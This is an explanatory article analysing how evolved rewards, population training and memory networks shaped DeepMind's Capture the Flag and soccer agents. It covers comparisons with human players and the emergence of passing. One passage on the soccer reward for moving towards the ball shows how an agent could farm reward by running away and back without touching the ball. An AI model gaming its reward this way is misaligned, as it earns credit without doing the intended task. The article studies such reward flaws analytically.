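In training, an agent's opponents improved along with it, so it might have defended more simply because it was attacked more often. The recorded matches avoid this problem because they used the same scripted opponents at every stage. But the fully trained agents beat these opponents in nearly every match, so the recordings show how much they defended against a team that posed little threat. Agents in the recorded matches also played alongside copies of themselves, which they never did in training.

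### Camping, following and defending

The preprint tracks three of the 32 behaviours through training:

| Behaviour | What the agent does | When it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent base camping | Waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear | Appeared early |
| Team-mate following | Stays close to a team-mate, for example one who is carrying the flag | Became very common midway, then mostly disappeared |
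| Home base defence | Guards its own base | Increased again towards the end |

Camping works because a flag returns to its base after a capture. While one player carries the flag home, a teammate can wait where it will reappear and pick it up as soon as the first player scores. Human players use the same tactic. Camping also suits an agent with a high reward for picking up the flag, and it appeared early in training, when that reward was large. But the reward cannot be the whole explanation, because Jaderberg and colleagues observed no camping in agents that evolved their rewards in the same way but had an ordinary memory network instead of the FTW agent's two-speed one. The two populations may have evolved different reward weights, but the preprint does not report whether they did.

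An agent that follows a flag carrier can tag pursuers and pick up the flag if the carrier drops it. But both players are then in the same place, so neither is guarding the base or waiting for the next flag. Jaderberg and colleagues write in DeepMind's 2019 account that agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". This fits the late increase in defence, since a team gains more from a second player who does a different job.

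The fully trained agents no longer followed a team-mate who had the flag, although their networks still registered that the team-mate had it. The researchers tested what the network registered by trying to predict facts about the game from its internal activity. After 45,000 games, information about whether the team-mate was holding the flag was spread over many of the network's units. By about 200,000 games, a single unit indicated it reliably, and the fully trained agents still had such a unit.

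The FTW agent played most like humans after 200,000 games of training. According to the graph in DeepMind's 2019 account, the agents overtook strong human players at around 180,000 games, so their play was most human-like when they were about as good as the best humans in the tournament. Their play became less human-like as they trained for another 250,000 games.

### Did the new weights change how the agents played?

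Evolution raised the penalty for conceding, but this may not be why the agents defended more. Jaderberg and colleagues do not claim that it was. They write that defence "resurges" towards the end of training, so it must have been more common at some earlier stage and then declined. If the penalty was lower at that stage, as their account of the weights suggests, the earlier defending occurred without a large penalty.

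What a weight does depends on more than its size. The internal return from the previous section can be rewritten as a sum over the 13 events:

J_inner = w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + … + w₁₃N₁₃

Here w₁ is the weight of the first event and N₁ is the expected number of times that event occurs under the agent's current policy, with later occurrences counted for less. When the agent switches policies, the weights stay the same and only the Ns change. Reinforcement learning therefore favours defending if doing so increases the sum. Whether it does depends on how often the opponents score, how many of their captures the agent can prevent and what it gives up by staying at its base.

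The numbers in the next table are invented. They give the net gain per match from staying at home, counting only the opposing captures prevented and the pick-ups given up.

| Situation | Captures prevented | Pick-ups given up | Penalty per capture | Reward per pick-up | Net gain from staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.95 |
| Beginners, penalty doubled | 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.90 |
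| Experts | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Experts, penalty doubled | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Experts, pick-up reward halved | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Experts who defend better | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

Doubling the penalty for letting opponents score makes almost no difference to beginners, whose opponents seldom score. Among experts, either doubling that penalty or halving the reward for picking up the flag makes defending worthwhile. Defending also becomes worthwhile if the agents get better at it, even if the reward weights stay the same. In DeepMind's experiment, the penalty rose, the pick-up reward fell and the agents became more skilful, all in the same run.

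The same applies to tagging. By the end of training, the agents hit their target in 80% of valid attempts. If an agent had hit only 40% at some earlier point, the improvement alone would have doubled the average reward per attempt, just as doubling the weight would have. The agents' networks also represented useful facts about the flags before they represented much about tagging or the team-mate's situation. Agents could therefore have moved from collecting flags to fighting and defending even with fixed rewards, because they learned the easier parts of the game first.

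Another explanation is that copying passed on policies and reward weights together. Suppose an agent with a high penalty for conceding had learned to defend well for some unrelated reason. If it won often, both its defending and its high penalty would spread through the population.

There is better evidence that the evolved rewards as a whole affected play. The researchers tested several agents on "fetch", a version of the game without opponents in which two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they can. None of the agents below had trained on fetch.

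| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Population with Quake's points, ordinary memory network | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards, ordinary memory network | 23 |
| Population with evolved rewards, two-speed memory network (FTW) | 37 |

The agents in the first two rows had the same network and training set-up except for their rewards, so the evolved rewards probably account for most of the difference between 14 and 23 flags. But the comparison replaced all 13 weights together, so the result can't be traced to any one of them. It also doesn't test defence, because fetch has no opponents. The further rise to 37 came with a change of network, so the rewards were only one influence on how the agents played.

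To test the penalty, researchers could copy an agent from the middle of training and change only the weight for an opposing capture in one of the two copies. Both copies would then train for the same number of games, with the same selection of partners and opponents and the outer loop switched off. If the copy with the larger penalty defended more, and repeat tests with other agents gave the same result, the penalty would be the cause. *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, a Stanford student project, uses a similar design in a two-player strategy game of 20 turns. It varies how heavily the reward counts losses and what actions cost, but keeps the available actions and starting position the same. Jaderberg and colleagues ran no comparable test on their Capture the Flag agents.

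## Did the evolved rewards make the Capture the Flag agents win more?

The evolved rewards probably helped the agents win, but the clearest measure of their effect is the rise from 14 to 23 flags in fetch, the test without opponents. The full FTW agent beat almost every human team in a tournament, though its memory network and quick reactions contributed to those wins along with its rewards.

### Five training conditions

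Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents under five conditions:

| Condition | Reward | Practice partners | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, wins only | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Copies of itself | Ordinary |
| Self-play, Quake points | Quake's points | Copies of itself | Ordinary |
| Population, Quake points | Quake's points | A population of agents | Ordinary |
| FTW without the two-speed network | Evolved rewards | A population of agents | Ordinary |
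| FTW | Evolved rewards | A population of agents | Two-speed |

DeepMind's researchers ran the series once on indoor mazes and once on outdoor landscapes. To rate the agents, they drew teams at random from a pool that also contained Quake's scripted bots and had them play on maps the agents had not seen in training.

Moving from self-play to a population introduces more varied partners and the whole outer loop at the same time. It also means training many agents instead of one, which takes more computing.

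The best test of evolved rewards therefore compares the population rewarded with Quake points to FTW without the two-speed network, since these two conditions differ only in their rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues chart the win probabilities but give no figure for this pair in the text. They write only that the combination of components gave "superior performance".

The graph in Jaderberg and colleagues' 2019 DeepMind account leaves out both of these conditions. It shows the FTW agents reaching an Elo rating of nearly 1,600, while the self-play agent with Quake points levels off below strong human players. The wins-only agent stays near 500, the rating of an agent that acts at random. The FTW agents' lead over the agent with Quake points combines the effects of the population, the evolved rewards and the new network, so it can't be credited to the rewards alone.

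### What changed along with the rewards

Even the best comparison does not isolate the effect of evolution, because the evolved tables also covered more events than Quake's points and included penalties. Some of the benefit could have come from this longer list, which the researchers wrote themselves. A population with a fixed reward of +1 or −1 for each of the 13 events would have separated the two effects, but it was not among the five conditions.

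The overall size of the rewards also differed. The evolved weights started at different scales, so selection could favour agents whose rewards were a size that suited the learning algorithm. The scale of the Quake points was fixed, although the outer loop could partly compensate by changing those agents' learning rate or their bonus for varied actions.

The benefit may also come from evolved rewards changing during training. To test this, researchers could train a new population from the first game with its rewards fixed at a successful agent's final values. If the new population did as well as the old one, the final values would be enough. If it did worse, the changes during training probably mattered, for example the large early reward for picking up the flag.

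The researchers appear to have trained one population per condition on each type of map. Repeating the training a few times would show whether evolved rewards reliably beat Quake's points or whether one population happened to find good reward values.

### The two-speed network

The FTW agent's memory network consists of two LSTMs, a standard type of network that carries information forward from one step to the next. The fast LSTM updates at every step, 15 times a second. The slow one updates once every τ steps, where τ starts between 5 and 20, or between a third of a second and 1.3 seconds.

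At each of its updates, the slow part outputs a forecast P, which is a probability distribution over a set of numbers that will help determine the agent's next actions. The fast part takes in each new image and outputs its own distribution, Q, over the same numbers. The agent acts on a random sample from Q. Leaving out the side tasks and some smaller terms, training maximizes

E[R] − β D(Q ‖ P),

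where R is the return and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q equals P and grows as they move apart. The number β is the agreement weight, one of the settings that the outer loop evolves. The penalty discourages the fast part from departing from the forecast unless the new image makes a departure worthwhile. Because each forecast has to last for τ steps, the slow part has to represent facts that stay relevant for a while.

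A slow part also reduces the number of updates between distant events. Ten seconds of play contain 150 steps, so an ordinary network has to carry information through 150 updates. With τ = 15, the slow part carries it through only ten. Training also works back through fewer updates when it adjusts how the network handled an earlier image because of a later reward.

The FTW agent also had an external memory, a store that its network could write to and read from. Jaderberg and colleagues found that in indoor mazes, once an agent had discovered the entrances to both bases, it mainly recalled memories formed at those entrances. The agents with ordinary networks used a single LSTM, so the last row of the table of conditions adds the second speed, the forecasts and the external memory together.

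A later experiment shows how much the memory network can matter when the rewards evolve in the same way. Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept every component of the FTW agent and its training except the memory network. They then measured how often the agents beat Quake's level-4 bots, the second-strongest of five levels:

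| Memory network | Win rate against level-4 bots |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 50% |
| Two speeds, without extra training terms | 62% |
| Two speeds, with extra training terms | Nearly 90% |

The extra terms pushed three versions of the policy to agree. One used only recent observations, another relied on long-term memory without seeing new images, and the third used both and played the game. Adding a slow part without these terms helped only a little.

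With an ordinary network, evolved rewards produced an agent that won only half its matches against these bots. Stooke and colleagues didn't test Quake's points, so their results can't show whether agents with fixed rewards would have done worse. The 40-point difference also doesn't measure how much the FTW agent's own network contributed, because that network had a different design.

### Fetching flags without opponents

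For the fetch test, Jaderberg and colleagues played 10,000 matches on indoor maps. Their results also include the self-play agent with Quake points, which shows what each step added:

| Agent | Flags per match | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake points | 9 | – |
| Population, Quake points | 14 | 5 (56%) |
| FTW without the two-speed network | 23 | 9 (64%) |
| FTW | 37 | 14 (61%) |

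The network increased the number of flags fetched the most, but the evolved rewards, the population and the network each raised it by about the same percentage.

The size of each step could depend on the order in which the researchers added the components. They never combined the two-speed network with Quake's points, which leaves a gap in the results:

| | Ordinary network | Two-speed network |
|---|---|---|
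| Quake points | 14 | Not tested |
| Evolved rewards | 23 | 37 |

If the missing agent, with the better network but no evolved rewards, had collected 23 flags, evolved rewards would have added 14 flags with the better network, compared with nine with the ordinary one. If it had collected 35, they would have added only two, which would mean that a good enough network removes most of their benefit. Without a result for this agent, it is unclear how much the evolved rewards contributed to the agent that beat people.

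Fetch scores also don't predict winning well. Quake's scripted bots come in five levels that differ in aim, reaction time and aggression, yet all five collected about 14 flags. The population with Quake points matched the bots at fetch, but that is weak evidence about which of them would win a real match.

The researchers also trained agents on fetch, with a reward of 1 for each pick-up and each capture. These specialists collected 30 flags with the ordinary network and 44 with the two-speed one. The corresponding agents trained on Capture the Flag each collected seven fewer. The FTW agent, which had never practised fetch, collected 37 flags, 84% as many as the two-speed specialists.

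Part of the FTW agent's advantage came from teamwork. Jaderberg and colleagues report that two copies of the agent learned to coordinate their movements through the maze, which helped them collect flags more efficiently. Agents with fewer components did not learn to do this, according to the same report. Evolved rewards were not enough to produce this coordination, since it appeared only with the two-speed network.

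### Was the wins-only agent a fair baseline?

The agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, but the test put it at a disadvantage because discounting reduced the value of a win to almost zero until the last half-minute of a match. The researchers did not try a higher discount factor.

The agents' learning method made the problem worse. This agent learned from each match in 45 segments, and only the last contained a reward. In the other 44, it had to learn from its own predictions of future reward, which were uninformative at first. Useful predictions would have had to spread backwards from the end of the match, one segment at a time, while discounting shrank them at every step.

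The agent also trained without a population, so it played only against copies of itself and no outer loop adjusted its learning rate. That can't be the whole explanation, since the self-play agent rewarded with Quake points had the same disadvantages and still improved. But a population that learned from wins alone, with a discount factor of 0.9999 or higher, would have been a much stronger baseline.

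Agents have learned without a shaping reward in Generals.io, a strategy game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared four pairs of training runs. In each pair, one run had only a sparse reward, and the other also had a potential-based shaping reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

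The runs with shaping were behind on average for the first 1,500 training iterations. They then pulled ahead, and by iteration 5,000 they led by 149 Elo points on average and won 75% of direct games. By iteration 10,000 the average lead had fallen to 93 points, but the four pairs differed widely:

| Pair | Lead of the run with shaping, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| A | +2 |
| B | −1 |
| C | +152 |
| D | +219 |

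In two of the four pairs, the agent without shaping ended up as strong as the agent with it. But these games lasted at most 1,024 turns, compared with 4,500 steps in Capture the Flag, and the agents did not have to work from a first-person image. The result makes it more plausible that a better-designed learner could master Capture the Flag from wins alone, but it doesn't show that one could.

The results also varied so much between pairs that a single pair could have been misleading. A researcher who had run only pair B would have concluded that shaping made no difference, while one who had run only pair D would have found a very large effect. If the Capture the Flag comparison had only one population per condition, its result could be misleading in the same way.

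This weakens the broader claim that Capture the Flag agents need frequent rewards to learn at all. It doesn't affect the case for evolved rewards over Quake's points, because agents received frequent rewards in both conditions.

### The tournament with 40 people

DeepMind recruited 40 people with experience of first-person video games and divided them into five tournaments of eight. The players received instructions and played two practice games against level-3 bots. Each person then played seven matches on indoor maps that neither people nor agents had seen. The system assigned team-mates and opponents at random from the other people, the FTW agents and the FTW agents without the two-speed network. Players did not know which kind of agent they were playing with and were not allowed to talk to one another.

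Seven matches per person is too few for a reliable individual rating, so the researchers pooled the results of the best eight players (20%) as "strong" humans and those of the other 32 as "average" humans. They chose the strong group by its performance in the tournament, so some of its members may have been lucky. If so, the rating for strong humans is a little too high, which makes the agents' lead over them more convincing.

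On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per five-minute match than a team of two FTW agents. People beat a pair of FTW agents only when they had an agent as a team-mate, and these mixed teams had only a 5% chance of winning.

PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag* gives win probabilities of 74% for teams of agents, 52% for strong humans and 43% for average humans. These are presumably averages over many combinations of team-mates and opponents. They can't be the chances in direct matches between agents and people, since 74% and 52% add up to more than 100%. Averaging would also explain why the contest looks much closer in these figures than in the 16-flag gap.

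Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) mention a survey in which participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than human players. The agents had never trained with people, so they did not need familiar partners to cooperate.

The tournament does not show whether evolved rewards helped the agents win, because both kinds of agent in it had evolved rewards and no agent trained on Quake's points took part. The results show that the complete method produced a strong player, but agents with the same network and fixed rewards might have beaten people too. The agents also had far more experience than the people. Each agent had trained for about 450,000 matches, while each person had played this version of the game for about 45 minutes, including practice.

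### Did the agents win because of fast aim?

Video game agents can beat people through speed and precision alone, without better tactics. Jaderberg and colleagues measured several differences between the FTW agents and the human players:

| Measure | FTW agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Tag attempts that hit | 80% | 48% |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
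| Average time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

The times come from short-range encounters, where the agents had a clear advantage. People did better at long range, possibly because they saw a sharper image and could aim more finely. An agent's image was 84 pixels wide, and it could turn only by fixed amounts.

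To test how much accuracy mattered, the researchers randomly discarded some of the agents' successful tags. Discarding 40% of them lowers an accuracy of 80% to the human level of 48%. Against a team of level-3 bots, the agents' chance of winning fell from 100% at full accuracy to 90% at 40% accuracy. At human-level accuracy, they still won more often than people did against the same bots, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Accurate tagging therefore seems to explain much of the agents' margin of victory against these bots, but little of how often they won.

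The researchers used a similar method to slow the agents down. The game ignored some of an agent's tags, so the agent needed more attempts and took longer on average to hit an opponent. The agents won just as often with an average time of 375 ms, but their win rate fell to 85% at 448 ms, which is still much faster than the human average of 627 ms. The method also did not change the agents' perception, so they could still react at once to a dropped flag or an approaching opponent.

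These tests may underestimate what slower agents could do, because the researchers did not retrain them. An agent that learned to rely on hitting 80% of its targets may keep starting fights it now loses. With further training, it might learn to avoid them.

DeepMind later trained agents that had a delay from the start. These agents saw each image 267 ms late, which is four steps of the game. If the delay simply adds to the 258 ms that ordinary agents took to attempt a tag, the total is 525 ms, close to the human figure of 559 ms. Jaderberg and colleagues report how often people beat the delayed agents:

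| Human players | Win rate against delayed agents |
|---|---|
| Intermediate players | 12% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Testers who looked for weaknesses | 30% |

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. Their advantage therefore came mostly from handling the flags, which depends on navigation, timing and teamwork. This is much better evidence against the idea that the agents won through fast aim than the earlier tests provided, because the opponents were people and the agents had learned to play with the delay.

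Fast reactions probably still contributed to the original results. Strong players won about a fifth of their matches against delayed agents, while no all-human team in the 2018 tournament beat a pair of undelayed agents. The two sets of matches may have differed in other ways, such as the mix of teammates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

If agents with evolved rewards beat agents with Quake points in matches, better aim may also be part of the reason. Both groups had the same images and controls, so neither had a built-in advantage in speed. But the evolved reward for tagging roughly doubled during training, which may have led the agents with evolved rewards to practise tagging more. Better aim cannot explain the rise from 14 to 23 flags in fetch, where there is nobody to tag.

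### The professional testers

The 40 participants had little time to look for weaknesses in the agents' play. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore asked two professional games testers to play as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents. Unlike the tournament players, the testers could talk to each other throughout.

The testers began on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours of practice, they could beat the agents consistently. They had played exploratory matches to learn the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps of the level, and worked out how to capture flags while avoiding those routes. Their plan depended on telling each other exactly where they were.

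The researchers then changed the map for every match, as in training, and the testers could no longer find a strategy that worked consistently. Even after 12 hours of practice, the testers won 25% of matches and drew 6.3%, so the agents won about 69%. IEEE Spectrum's *deep mind gets software agents to work together* points out that the testers' success on the fixed map appeared only in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* article.

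The testers had the advantage of playing the same agents on the same map for six hours. They could learn the layout, study how the agents played, and use one defeat to prepare for the next match. The agents' networks no longer learned during the matches, so an agent could remember what it saw within a match but could not use it to prepare for the next one.

Training gave the agents little reason to hide their preferred routes. Each match took place on a newly chosen map, usually with different players, so an opponent had little chance to learn an agent's habits on one map and exploit them. The outer loop judged reward tables by wins in these matches, so a table that led to efficient but predictable routes could do well, even though two people with enough time to take notes on those routes could beat the resulting agent.

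## How did the soccer agents' rewards evolve, and did teamwork follow?

As DeepMind's first soccer agents trained, their evolved rewards put less weight on chasing the ball, and team-mates began to spread out and make long passes. The agents were not rewarded for passing or good positioning, so Liu and colleagues present the result as cooperation that emerged from competition between teams. It is less clear that the changing rewards caused the teamwork, because the researchers did not train a comparison population with the same rewards at fixed weights.

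The soccer agents' internal reward had four components, compared with 13 in Capture the Flag. But the outer loop could now change how far ahead each reward counted as well as how much it was worth.

### The game

Liu and colleagues built a two-against-two soccer game in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and released it for other researchers to use. Each player is a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It can push itself forwards or backwards, turn around its vertical axis and press down to jump. A gentle turn steers the player, and a hard turn makes it spin and kick the ball with its arms.

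A player chooses a new action every 0.05 seconds. A match lasts at most 45 seconds, or 900 actions, and ends as soon as either team scores. Players pass through each other, so there are no fouls. If the ball goes out, the game puts it back a short random distance towards the centre of the pitch, with no penalty. The players and the ball start each match in random positions. In training, the pitch varied in size from 20 by 15 metres to 28 by 21.

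Each agent received 93 numbers describing its own movement, the ball, the goals and corners, and the positions and movements of the other three players, so it did not have to learn from images. Matches also had one-fifth as many actions as in Capture the Flag, which made it easier to work out which actions had led to a goal.

### Four reward channels

Liu and colleagues divided the internal reward into four reward channels, each with its own weight:

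| Channel | What it measures | How often it can be non-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The agent's team scores | At most once per match |
| Conceding | The opponents score (a penalty) | At most once per match |
| Moving towards the ball | The player's speed in the direction of the ball, or zero if it is moving away | Every step |
| Moving the ball towards the goal | The ball's speed in the direction of the opponents' goal | Every step |

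The last two are shaping rewards. A beginner that moves at random rarely scores, but it often moves towards the ball and can learn from that immediately.

The reward for moving towards the ball is

r = max(0, v · u),

where v is the player's velocity and u is an arrow of length 1 that points from the player to the ball. A player that runs straight at the ball at 2 metres per second gets 2 at each step. If it runs at an angle of 60 degrees to that line, it gets 1. If it runs directly away, v · u is −2, but the cut-off at zero turns this into 0.

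The cut-off makes the reward easy to exploit. Suppose the ball is still and a player runs away from it for two seconds, then back for two seconds, always at 2 metres per second. It gets nothing on the way out and 40 × 2 = 80 on the way back. It can do this 11 times in a match and collect 880 without touching the ball. A player that starts five metres away, runs straight to the ball and stops gets only 100. Without the cut-off, each run away would subtract 80 and the round trip would add up to zero.

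Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rider rode in circles for the same reason, and Ng and colleagues traced such "bugs" to shaping rewards that are not derived from a potential function.

Removing the cut-off would not fully solve the problem, because the ball moves. The player's speed towards the ball equals the speed at which the gap closes plus the speed at which the ball moves away. A player can therefore earn a reward at every step by repeatedly knocking the ball ahead and chasing it, without ever closing the gap. It earns as much by dribbling towards its own goal as by attacking. The reward also encourages both team-mates to chase the ball at once.

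The reward for moving the ball towards the goal is safer. Liu and colleagues mention no cut-off for it, so a kick in the wrong direction loses as much reward as an equally long kick in the right direction gains. Ignoring discounting, the total depends only on how much closer the ball has come to the goal. The agent probably loses no reward when the game moves the ball back towards the centre for a throw-in, which would make throw-ins an exception.

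Scoring also ends the match, so the agent can no longer earn shaping rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, chasing the ball indefinitely for a reward of 2 per step is worth up to 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. If a goal were worth less than that, an agent that could score at any time would earn a higher return by continuing to chase the ball. The reward weights therefore have to be roughly right before the agent has an incentive to win.

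### Separate weights and discount factors

In the most elaborate version of the method, each channel also has its own discount factor. The inner loop then maximizes

J = E[ Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ,ₜ ],

where j runs over the four channels, αⱼ is the weight of channel j, γⱼ is its discount factor and rⱼ,ₜ is what it pays at step t. The simpler versions also had a weight for each of their rewards, but used one discount factor for all of them.

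A discount factor is easier to interpret as a length of time. A steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 1 / (1 − γ), as if the agent counted that many steps in full and ignored the rest. This number is the agent's horizon. At 0.05 seconds per step, the horizons are:

| Discount factor | Horizon in steps | Horizon in seconds | Value now of a reward of 1 in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
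| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.0000000007 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.82 |

Discounting reduces a reward's value gradually, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a goal five seconds away still counts for 37% of its value. At γ = 0.999, the horizon covers an entire 45-second match.

A single discount factor creates a conflict. Scoring requires a long horizon, but a long horizon also adds up more of the reward for chasing. Suppose an agent can either chase the ball for ten seconds, earning 1 per step, or take up a position that leads to a goal worth 100 after ten seconds:

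| Discount factors | Value of chasing | Value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for both | 87 | 13 |
| 0.999 for both | 181 | 82 |
| 0.9 for chasing, 0.999 for the goal | 10 | 82 |

Chasing is worth more than the goal with either shared discount factor, but separate factors reverse this. A smaller weight on chasing could reverse it too, but would weaken the chasing reward at every step. A short horizon leaves the immediate reward at full strength, which is useful to an agent that is still learning to move. Liu and colleagues point out that it should also make learning easier, because the agent has to predict its chasing reward only a moment ahead.

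Separate discount factors can make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose chasing would bring a single reward of 2, and holding position would bring a goal worth 1 five seconds later. One second before the choice, the chase is worth 2 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.24 and the goal 0.89, so holding position is better. At the moment of choice, the chase is worth 2 and the goal 0.90, so the agent chases. A single discount factor for both rewards would prevent this reversal, because both values would grow by the same proportion as the choice came closer.

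### What differed from Capture the Flag

The soccer agents used the same basic cycle of training, copying and mutation as the Capture the Flag agents, with several changes:

| | Capture the Flag | Soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 30 agents | 32 agents |
| Choice of players | Favours similar skill | Uniformly random |
| Strength of a team | Sum of its players' Elo ratings | Average of its players' Elo ratings |
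| When an agent copies another | The "70%" rule, which is ambiguous | Its expected win rate against the other is below 47% |
| Settings it inherits | All of them | Each with a 50% chance |
| Mutation | 5% chance per setting | 10% chance per setting |
| Discount factor | Fixed at 0.99 | Evolves |
| Experience it learns from | Very recent play | A store of past play |

Random matchmaking gave each agent more varied teammates and opponents, but it also produced more one-sided matches, which are less useful for measuring skill. The 47% threshold corresponds to a rating gap of about 21 points. Because soccer results depend heavily on luck, ratings changed very slowly. A win over an equal team added 0.05 points, so a short lucky run could not move an agent across the threshold.

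An agent that copied another took its whole network, but had an even chance of keeping its own value for each reward weight and other setting. With four reward weights, it had only a 1 in 16 chance of inheriting the full set. This mixing, which Liu and colleagues call "cross-over", can help the outer loop separate useful weights from those that happened to belong to a strong player. It also means that a copied network usually continues training with a different mix of rewards from the one it was trained on.

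An agent could first copy another after learning from two billion steps of play, and could do so again after at least 400 million more each time. By 80 billion steps, it would have had about 195 chances to copy. Even if it took every chance, any one setting would mutate only about 20 times, roughly the same as in Capture the Flag.

The inner loop used a different learning method because the soccer controls are continuous and an agent has no fixed list of actions to compare. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from any combination of controls in a given situation. Training then adjusts the policy's actions in the direction that the critic predicts will raise the return. When the reward channels are separate, the critic predicts a return for each of the four rewards.

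This learning is off-policy, meaning an agent can learn from actions that an earlier version of its policy chose. Each agent draws sequences of up to 40 steps from a store of past play, often reusing the same experience. It corrects for actions that its current policy would be less likely to choose. Old matches can mislead an agent because the other players have since changed, so Liu and colleagues limited the age of the stored play. After an agent copied another, it stopped learning until its store had filled with new matches.

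### How the rewards evolved

Liu and colleagues report these trends in the weights and horizons:

| Channel | Weight | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Higher than conceding early in training | Lengthened |
| Conceding | Fell towards zero, then rose late in training | Lengthened |
| Moving towards the ball | Quickly lost relative importance | Shortened once agents had learned basic movements |
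| Moving the ball towards the goal | No trend described | Lengthened |

The reward for moving towards the ball lost influence as both its weight and its horizon shrank, which fits its role as an aid for beginners. The reward for moving the ball towards the goal remains useful for longer, since a team has to do this to score, and its longer horizon gives credit for actions that prepare an attack.

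The fall in the conceding penalty is more surprising, because scoring and conceding affect the match result symmetrically. The first goal ends the match and a draw counts as half a win, so scoring is worth half a point more than a draw and conceding half a point less. An internal reward that reproduced these values would give the two events equal and opposite weights.

Liu and colleagues interpret the change as agents learning first to score and then to defend as well. Beginners can prevent few goals, so a large penalty for conceding would mostly add noise to their learning. It might also discourage them from attacking if attacks often left their own goal open. The Capture the Flag agents' penalty for a capture by the opposing team also rose during training.

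The discount factor also rose over time in the versions that had only one. The critic's learning rate fell. The bonus for varied actions fell too, so the agents gradually explored less.

Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment three times from different random starts to test which trends were reliable. The critic's learning rate and the bonus for varied actions evolved in the same way each time. The researchers argue that a setting with little effect on performance should evolve less consistently, because selection would act on other settings instead. They do not claim that the reward weights evolved consistently, so the repeated runs support the conceding penalty's fall and rise less strongly than the change in learning rate.

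### From chasing to long passes

Early in training, agents rapidly increased their average speed towards the ball. Later they chased it less and learned, for example, to kick it upfield. The share of time team-mates spent at least five metres apart first fell, as both crowded the ball, and then rose.

Liu and colleagues counted a pass when two teammates kicked the ball consecutively, and an interception when the next kick came from an opponent. Neither passes nor interceptions became more common overall. But passes of more than ten metres increased sharply, while interceptions over that distance stayed level. By the end of training, these long passes were as frequent as long interceptions.

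Some long passes must have been accidental, since the definition does not require the kicker to aim at anyone. If each of the other three players were equally likely to reach a long kick first, interceptions would be twice as common as passes, because there are two opponents and one team-mate. Equal numbers of passes and interceptions suggest that agents kicked towards their team-mates, or that the team-mates were better placed to receive the ball. This comparison is rough because players do not stand in random places.

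In the researchers' match videos, agents also repeatedly cross the ball from the side of the pitch to a team-mate in the centre. The receiver often appears to anticipate the pass and changes direction to meet it. This is better evidence of coordination than the pass count, although the researchers chose the examples.

### Did agents take their team-mates into account?

Liu and colleagues also measured how much an agent's actions depended on where the other players were. At each step, they replaced one part of the agent's observation, such as its team-mate's position, with ten valid alternatives, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. They call this measure counterfactual policy divergence. A value of zero means the replaced information makes no difference to the agent's choice.

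They tested the positions of the ball, the team-mate, each opponent separately and both opponents together. The ball's position quickly became the most important. For about the first five billion steps, while the agents were mostly chasing the ball, the other players' positions had a fairly constant influence. The team-mate's position then became increasingly important, and mattered more than either opponent's alone. Later, the opponents' combined influence grew relative to the team-mate's.

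The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on how random the policy is as well as how much its preferred action changes. The soccer agents draw each action from a bell curve. For two bell curves with the same width σ, whose centres are a distance d apart, the divergence is

d² / 2σ².

If an agent's actions became half as variable, the same shift in its preferred action would produce four times the divergence. The bonus for varied actions fell during training, so part of the rise could come from policies becoming less random. This effect alone would not favour the team-mate over an opponent, so the comparison between the two is more informative than the rise itself.

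The measure also does not show what an agent uses the information for. An agent might watch its team-mate in order to pass, or to reach the ball first. The researchers could also apply this test only to agents without a recurrent policy, which keep no memory of earlier steps, because changing one observation for an agent with memory would conflict with what it had already stored.

### The passing test

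A more direct test put one player in possession of the ball with two opponents in front of it and a team-mate to the left or right. Liu and colleagues ran it with the same agent at two stages of training. They counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds of 100 trials for each arrangement:

| Training steps | Position of team-mate | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
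| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

These are counts of events, not percentages of trials, since the 31 passes and 90 interceptions in the second row add up to more than 100. Across both arrangements, passes rose from 31 to 132 and interceptions fell from 190 to 51.

At five billion steps, the agent always tried to dribble, wherever its team-mate stood, so the 31 passes it made then were probably accidental. Some of the later passes may have been too. But the later agent changed its play according to where its team-mate was, and in one example the team-mate passed the ball straight back. This is the strongest evidence that the agent had learned to use a team-mate.

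The trained agent passed 76 times to the left and 56 times to the right. The two arrangements are mirror images, so an agent that understood both sides equally well should have got similar results. The test also covers only one agent, so it cannot show how common passing was across the population.

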